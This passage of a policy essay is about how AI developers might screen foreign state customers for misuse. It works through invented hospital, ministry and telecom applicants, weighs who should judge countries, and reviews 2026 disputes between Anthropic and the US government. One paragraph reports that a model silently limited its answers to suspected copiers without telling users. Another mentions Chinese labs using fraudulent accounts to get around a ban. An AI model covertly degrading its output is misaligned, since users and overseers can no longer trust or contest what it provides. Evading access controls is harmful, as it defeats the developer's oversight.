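Customers also need to know the triggers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, cites the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Publishing the triggers won't remove that fear, since the US government can still intervene. But it would let customers distinguish the developer's reasons for cutting them off from the government's.

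Finally, the developer records which findings led to its decision and gives the applicant a short version. The US government's approach in the summer of 2026 is an example to avoid. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, officials spent about eight weeks on their framework for reviewing frontier models without publishing criteria or timelines, and never published how they chose the organisations that got early access. The DeepMind researcher's framework would fix only part of this. Staff would learn each year how often leaders had overruled the company's reviewers, but lawyer-client privilege would cover the findings, so a refused applicant would have no findings to appeal against.

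### Three invented applicants

A group of twelve hospitals in a country with weak courts wants API access to summarise patient records. An interior ministry wants a leading model hosted in its country to work on "case files". The country holds real elections that governments sometimes lose, but no outsider can inspect its security services. A telecom company wants the weights of a leading model, which it would use to run its network and answer customers. The company is registered in a well-governed third country, but a state enterprise from an embargoed country owns 60% of it.

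| | Hospital group | Interior ministry | Telecom company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal bar or barred owner | None | None | Barred majority owner |
| State misuse | High | High | Not assessed |
| Diversion | Medium | Low | Not assessed |
| Compelled access | High | High | Not assessed |
| The customer | No coercive powers, clean record | Commands the police, no outside oversight | Not assessed |
| Outcome | API access with limits | Hosting refused, small API account offered | Refused |

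The country's ratings flag the hospitals' application, and the reviewer worries mainly that the police could order a search of admissions for injured protesters. The developer can set up the account to accept one patient's record at a time, which prevents a single search across all of them. An officer could still enter records one by one, but the developer would notice thousands of extra requests, which it can count without keeping their contents. The police could also seize the records and run them through an open model, so these limits mainly keep the developer's model out of the search.

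Elections alone don't show that the ministry can be trusted with the model, because voters can't see what the security services do. If the model ran in a local data centre, police under the ministry's command could enter the building. If the ministry also kept the logs, nobody else could detect abuse. The developer therefore refuses to host the model locally or let the ministry use it on case files. It offers the passport office an API account that only translates forms, and keeps the logs on its own servers. The ministry may well use an open model for its case files instead.

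The developer can refuse the telecom company because of who owns it, without screening further. Export law might not forbid the transfer now that the US control on weights is gone, though sanctions or a catch-all control could still apply. If they don't, the refusal would rest on the developer's own ownership rule. The company would also find it hard to buy advanced chips to run the model because of its parent.

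### One changed fact for each

Suppose the army seizes power in the hospitals' country six months after approval. The coup triggers a review within days, but the approval stands because the hospitals still have no coercive powers, the one-record limit still works, and the developer can still close the account. BSR advises companies to weigh the harm of leaving a market as well as the harm of staying, and here leaving would mostly harm patients. The developer would review the approval again if the new government put a military officer in charge of the hospitals.

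Suppose parliament in the ministry's country creates an inspectorate that can open the security services' files, and its work leads to the conviction of two officers for illegal wiretaps. The ministry would then get some of what it wants, though it wouldn't if the inspectorate existed only on paper. The developer could allow case-file work if officers enter a warrant number for each case, and could host the model in a data centre that its cloud partner runs with a live connection. Because the police could still reach the weights, the developer would choose a model only slightly better than the open ones.

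Now suppose the telecom company's owner sells its whole stake to a local pension fund. The application passes the ownership check, and the country's ratings are good. But a telecom company carries millions of people's calls, and its engineers may still have ties to the former owner. The developer offers API access, or a copy of a model weaker than the best open model, and checks a year later whether the sale was real. It doesn't provide the leading model's weights, because it couldn't take them back if the sale turned out to be a sham.

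### How published proposals compare

Several published proposals for controlling access to AI match the checks to the capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes three tiers. Anyone could use limited models for learning, even anonymously. More capable research models would require registration and proof of identity, and frontier models would go only to vetted organisations for vetted purposes. CEPI, an international funder of vaccine development, plans stricter verification for users of the riskier data and tools on its platform.

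Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. According to Carter and Butchello, anyone can use a version through an API, but only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. A commercial motive may explain this restriction just as well as safety does.

The proposals differ over what to check. Feldman, Feldman and Anton argue in *Know Your Scientist* (2026) that filters work badly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. They would instead verify and monitor users, starting with research institutions that vouch for their own people. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal to give cyber defenders better access than attackers, combines limits on the model with identity checks and monitoring, and calls for research into detecting dangerous requests as they arrive.

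Vouching works well for a university biologist. It would help somewhat with the hospital group if a respected medical association confirmed who ran it. It would not help with the ministry, which would be vouching for itself. A state university under pressure might also vouch for a security service's front company, which is a reason to rate compelled access before accepting anyone's word.

Guidance on business and human rights gives more attention to the country. The OECD says a company should know about corruption, conflict and human rights abuse in the place of use. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and rights groups, wants companies to complete a detailed human rights impact assessment before operating in a sensitive region. BSR suggests choosing which industries to serve in such markets, which would favour the hospitals over the ministry without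 requiring the company to judge the courts.

Investors put the burden of proof on the company. In its guide to surveillance firms, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) argues that a firm unable to answer detailed human rights questions does not belong in a responsible portfolio. A developer could treat a security agency the same way and refuse a ministry's case files if the ministry failed to explain who oversees it. The same rule would be harsh on a small clinic with no lawyer.

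These proposals rest mainly on consultation and expert judgement. Carter and Butchello interviewed developers, funders and other experts, and BSR worked with software companies. The DeepMind researcher drew on experience inside Google and wrote that no major cloud provider had adopted a comparable framework. Nobody has shown that any of these designs would stop a determined state customer.

### What screening would cost

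**Staff.** The DeepMind researcher's review body would have seven members who each spend at least a fifth of their time on it, which makes 1.4 full-time posts, or about 308 working days a year. In the earlier invented example, a country flag picked out 161 of 1,000 applicants, so the reviewers could spend a little under two days on each. With 100,000 applicants, the same rate would take about 140 full-time reviewers, which a large developer could afford but a start-up could not. The OECD advises setting criteria that flag high-risk sales without unnecessarily burdening the rest, and a developer that didn't flag routine use of ordinary models would need far fewer reviewers.

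The same body would have ten working days to review a sensitive contract and could extend that by ten more. A four-week delay is shorter than ENISA's wait for Mythos Preview, but it is still a serious loss for a defender when open models are only months behind. If the reviewers miss the deadline, the contract may go ahead. That is tolerable for an API account, which the developer can close later, but for weights a missed deadline should count as a refusal.

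By mid-2021, NSO said it had refused more than $300 million in sales on human rights grounds and lost more than $100 million in revenue by dropping customers. Honest applicants who are refused also lose out, but nobody records their losses. In the earlier example, reviewers wrongly refused 15 of them. Some could be accepted on appeal, just as Anthropic reopened the accounts of 42,000 users who appealed, but only if they know how to appeal.

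A barred owner can get around the screen by cutting its stake to 49% while keeping control. An agency can apply through a reseller, and BSR's *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels* (2022) notes that companies often don't know everyone their sales partners supply. The passport office can lend its account to the police, although an account that can only translate forms wouldn't be much use to them.

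The developer's own sales staff can game the screen too. NSO relied on its own sales staff for some of its information about customers, including questionnaires that sales managers filled in. Shift (2026), a non-profit that advises on business and human rights, wants company leaders to ask how they keep sales incentives from undermining such checks. One way to do this is to delay part of a commission until the customer has passed its first annual review.

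Giving reasons also helps dishonest applicants. If a developer tells a front company that its registered address gave it away, the company will rent a better address. The developer can instead state its finding, such as "we could not confirm who owns you", without revealing its method. An honest applicant can answer that by producing a shareholder register, which a front company would have to forge.

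## Who should make the judgement?

A developer can screen countries itself, but it may not be the right one to make the final decision. Its home government could decide instead, or a group of allied governments could decide together. Perhaps nobody should judge countries, and developers should act only against misuse they find. In June 2026 the US government took the decision away from Anthropic for 18 days, and the reactions abroad help show whose judgement other countries would accept.

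### The developer decides

The argument for the developer has three premises:

1. It knows better than anyone what its model can do and what misuse looks like.
2. It can refuse or cut off a customer at once.
3. It has a responsibility to prevent abuses linked to its products, whatever governments permit.

The third premise comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, a company should respect human rights even where the state doesn't. It should look for abuses connected with its products and use its influence over the customers responsible to stop them. If that fails, it should weigh the harm that leaving might do and consider ending the relationship. No court enforces the principles, but a developer that accepts them can't defend a sale to an abusive ministry just by pointing to an export licence.

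A developer can know its model well without knowing who controls the police in Amman, so the first premise covers only half of the judgement. Speed can also hurt customers. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts that Anthropic apologised on June 11, 2026 because Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy the technology. Customers can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about. Ferren argues that allies won't adopt a model if its developer can quietly reduce its performance.

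A duty to avoid helping abusers is also different from authority to judge countries. Whether a developer needs that authority depends largely on how many other sellers there are. If one of ten similar developers turns down a Kenyan hospital, the hospital can go to another, and few people would say the developer needed a mandate to choose its customers. If the three or four companies with the strongest models all exclude Kenya, the effect is close to that of a government ban, but the hospital has no court or parliament to complain to.

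Developers have money at stake too. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He still opposed building large AI data centres there, because that would give authoritarian governments power over the technology. He also acknowledged that investors could gain influence by promising more money. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic that September. There is no sign that Anthropic has since been lenient towards a Gulf customer, but if it had a customer in Qatar, it would have to judge a government whose fund owns part of the company.

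Amodei himself makes a version of the mandate objection in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He lists AI companies among the actors that might abuse powerful AI and says they lack the legitimacy of a state.

### The home government decides

Americans can vote out a government whose export policy they dislike, and Congress can change the law. The government also has embassies and intelligence services, which are better sources on a foreign ministry than anything a developer can buy. And it can bind every American developer, so a ministry that one refuses can't go to another.

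The weakness in the democratic premise is that the people most affected have no vote. That is true of all export controls, but most stop a delivery, while the June directive withdrew a service foreigners were already using. The Canadian government had gained access to Mythos earlier the same month (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*). Prime Minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

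The European Commission warned that US export controls on Anthropic "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, one of its vice-presidents, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to take part in the process instead of facing "something that gets imposed" (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*).

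All three governments had interests to promote. Carney already wanted Canada to depend less on American trade, and Virkkunen used the episode to call for faster work on European technology. Still, their complaints were fairly narrow. They objected to the lack of warning, to their exclusion from the decision and to friends being treated as risks. None denied that Washington has the right to control dangerous models. Consulting them would probably have met most of their objections, but consulting governments would do nothing for an Emirati dissident.

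Security experts disputed the government's competence. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), it had over 40 signatories after the first weekend, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. SC Media soon counted more than 100. The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Stamos said officials had apparently worried about Fable 5's ability to write a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw is exploitable. Attackers can build on such demonstrations, but defenders need them to know what to repair. He said only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack.

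Some signatories probably used the models in their own work, so they were not neutral. The government may also have had secret information. But it published no detailed reasons, so nobody outside could check whether its intelligence had improved the decision, which is the main advantage claimed for having the government decide.

The government's motives are a further problem. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A home government can be expected to look after its own country's interests, so it cannot be relied on to protect the residents of a friendly autocracy. Israeli officials, for example, pressed NSO to resume selling spyware to Saudi Arabia.

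### Allied governments decide together

A joint decision by several countries would depend less on any one country's politics. It would also be harder to evade, because countries such as Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the AI industry. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* makes both arguments and adds that existing export control groups are too slow for AI because they have many members, decide by consensus and update their lists infrequently. It proposes a smaller coalition, which could start as a transatlantic working group that settles disputes over access before they become public.

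The idea has industry support. At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in France in June 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada was in favour but that nothing binding came of it.

A small coalition can decide faster, but it represents fewer of the people it affects, and Kenya would have no more say in its own rating than it has now. American leadership could also defeat much of the arrangement's purpose. *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* (Li, 2026) describes global AI rules as increasingly shaped by US strategic interests. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access to a model whenever it sees fit, and unless Washington gave up some of that power, it could override its partners.

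Members would also be reluctant to rate one another poorly. Governments in Poland and Greece, both EU members, faced accusations of spying on their opponents, and a group of allies would have trouble calling either of them unfit. EU members have shared a regulation on surveillance exports since 2021 without agreeing on which buyers to refuse. Allies might do better to begin with procedural steps that don't require grading any country, such as agreeing on a minimum notice period before a cut-off and sharing what they know about particular agencies.

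### Nobody judges countries

The last position depends on a developer being able to see and stop misuse, and to write rules that apply equally to a ministry in Norway and one in Turkmenistan. These premises hold fairly well for ordinary API accounts but fail for some of the customers who could do the most harm. The US military is a well-documented example.

Anthropic made the Claude Gov models for national security agencies, and the Defense Department has used them through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a safeguard gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the safeguard can't block anything. Anthropic has no direct view of how the department uses the models, and its usage limits are purely contractual. A seller can't police a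 customer's use with so little information, so it has to judge the customer before signing.

At present the developer writes the rules on conduct, so the objection that it has no mandate applies here too.

### Anthropic and its own government

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well. It refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might spy on the military or sabotage its systems.

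*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) explains that a promise to obey the law was not enough because the government can lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. The same doubt applies to any other government's "legal authorities".

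Research on how leaders take power supports the concern. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, some of whom refuse illegal orders, and that a leader who can use AI for that work needs fewer people to agree. It recommends that developers prohibit such uses in their rules for models and in government contracts. Amodei's January essay similarly argues that AI could get around a democracy's safeguards because so few people are needed to operate it. The argument extrapolates from past coups, which needed many collaborators, and there is not yet a clear case of AI replacing them, but a developer that waited for one would act too late.

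The other side also appeals to democracy. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, published by a think tank that former Trump officials founded, Thayer (2026) adds the practical argument that commanders can't plan with confidence if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

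Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, so the disagreement is about whether it may attach conditions to a sale. Washington routinely attaches conditions when it sells weapons to foreign governments. The danger to operations also seems smaller than he suggests, because Anthropic had no way to switch off the model remotely in the department's systems. The department could refuse the terms and buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised these concerns.

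The courts have so far disagreed about the punishment:

- On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She added that the department was free to choose its supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) noted that a separate designation under another law was still before the federal appeals court in Washington.
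- On September 25 that court upheld the other designation (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

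Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas and another judge, Neomi Rao, stressed at the hearing in May that AI models are unpredictable. That is an odd reason to single out Anthropic, because every developer's models are unpredictable. In Lin's case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

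A developer may therefore apply the test to its own government, and a developer that applies it to foreign governments has little excuse for not doing so. Anthropic applied it only in part, because its surveillance limit covers only Americans. Amodei supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so the limit doesn't protect a journalist in Lisbon, for example. If the department had accepted both limits and then broken them, Anthropic would probably have found out from a whistleblower or a newspaper.

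Refusing also put a lot of money at risk. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A smaller company might have given way in February. By July, Anthropic was promising to "scale up our government collaboration" while it prepared to sell shares to the public.

These arguments favour dividing the work. Governments are better placed to decide on embargoes and irreversible transfers, such as those of model weights, if they publish their reasons. A developer is better placed to judge a particular state customer and set conditions for it. An applicant refused by either still needs an independent body to hear its case, which allied governments could set up.

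### Residents of badly governed states

A reporter in a country that jails journalists may need a capable model to search court documents more than any reporter in Denmark does, and she did not choose her government. If a developer excludes her country, she loses access because of the conduct of the people she is investigating. Hospitals there lose access for the same reason.

A screen that uses the country's rating only to decide how closely to examine a customer would let the reporter have an ordinary account. But the developer would have to be able to tell her from the interior ministry, which usually means knowing who its users are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that after the June directive, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Judging people individually is fairer than judging them by their country, but it requires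 more information about them, and a leak of that information could endanger a dissident.

Excluding residents is easier to defend for a model as dangerous as Mythos, if the exclusion is short. Hospitals in an excluded country still get some of the benefit. When Microsoft uses Mythos to find and repair a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Minsk that installs the update is safer too.

### Do refused buyers go elsewhere?

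Chinese and open models trail the best American ones by only months, so a ministry that is refused access could switch to one of them. The developer could then no longer monitor how the ministry uses AI. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the leading Chinese models already do most of what Fable 5 does. There is less evidence on whether buyers have switched.

| Buyer | Its situation | Where it turned |
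|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI labs | Barred by Anthropic | Claude again, through fraudulent accounts |
| European Commission | Still waiting for Mythos in July 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber, from OpenAI |
| France's domestic intelligence agency | Used the American company Palantir | ChapsVision, a French company |
| Canadian government | Lost access in June 2026 | No switch yet, but Carney called for more suppliers |

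None of the four turned to China for a replacement, and the Chinese labs went to great trouble to keep using an American model. But four cases are weak evidence, and France must have planned its change well before the June directive. The customers most likely to turn to a Chinese model are repressive agencies that nobody else will supply. They have no reason to announce it, and they can download an open model without buying anything.

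The table suggests that an abrupt cut-off can drive away buyers the seller wanted to keep. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian developer, told Axios that governments would work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative, so it gains from that view, but Carney's remarks support the same conclusion.

Substitution is therefore a good reason to offer a doubtful customer a limited account instead of nothing. It doesn't oblige a developer to sell a ministry tools for repression, since the developer would still be contributing to the harm.

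### Is "democracy" a label for alliance?

Amodei writes about using AI to defend democracies and to "defeat our autocratic adversaries". In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), he named China and Russia. Anthropic refuses customers from both countries but serves Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, and it has accepted money from Qatar. OpenAI promised to spread "democratic AI" and chose the United Arab Emirates as its first partner. In practice, the companies have ruled out autocracies that are rivals of the United States much more readily than those friendly to it.

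One defence of treating China more strictly than Vietnam is that China is a powerful autocracy with its own advanced AI industry, and so a greater military threat. That may be right, but this is a security argument, and a developer that relies on it should say so instead of presenting its list as a judgement about courts and elections.

The dispute with the Defense Department is better evidence that Amodei means what he says. His January essay called for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies, and a company that used "democracy" only to mean America's side would have had no reason to provoke the Pentagon. The evidence would be even stronger if Anthropic's limits had also protected foreigners.

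A developer can answer the objection by publishing its criteria and applying them to allies. Outsiders could then check whether an Italian interior ministry is held to the same criteria as a Malaysian one, and whether any allied agency fails them. Anthropic could start by publishing how Saudi Arabia and Vietnam fare on the compelled-access test it uses to exclude Chinese-owned companies.
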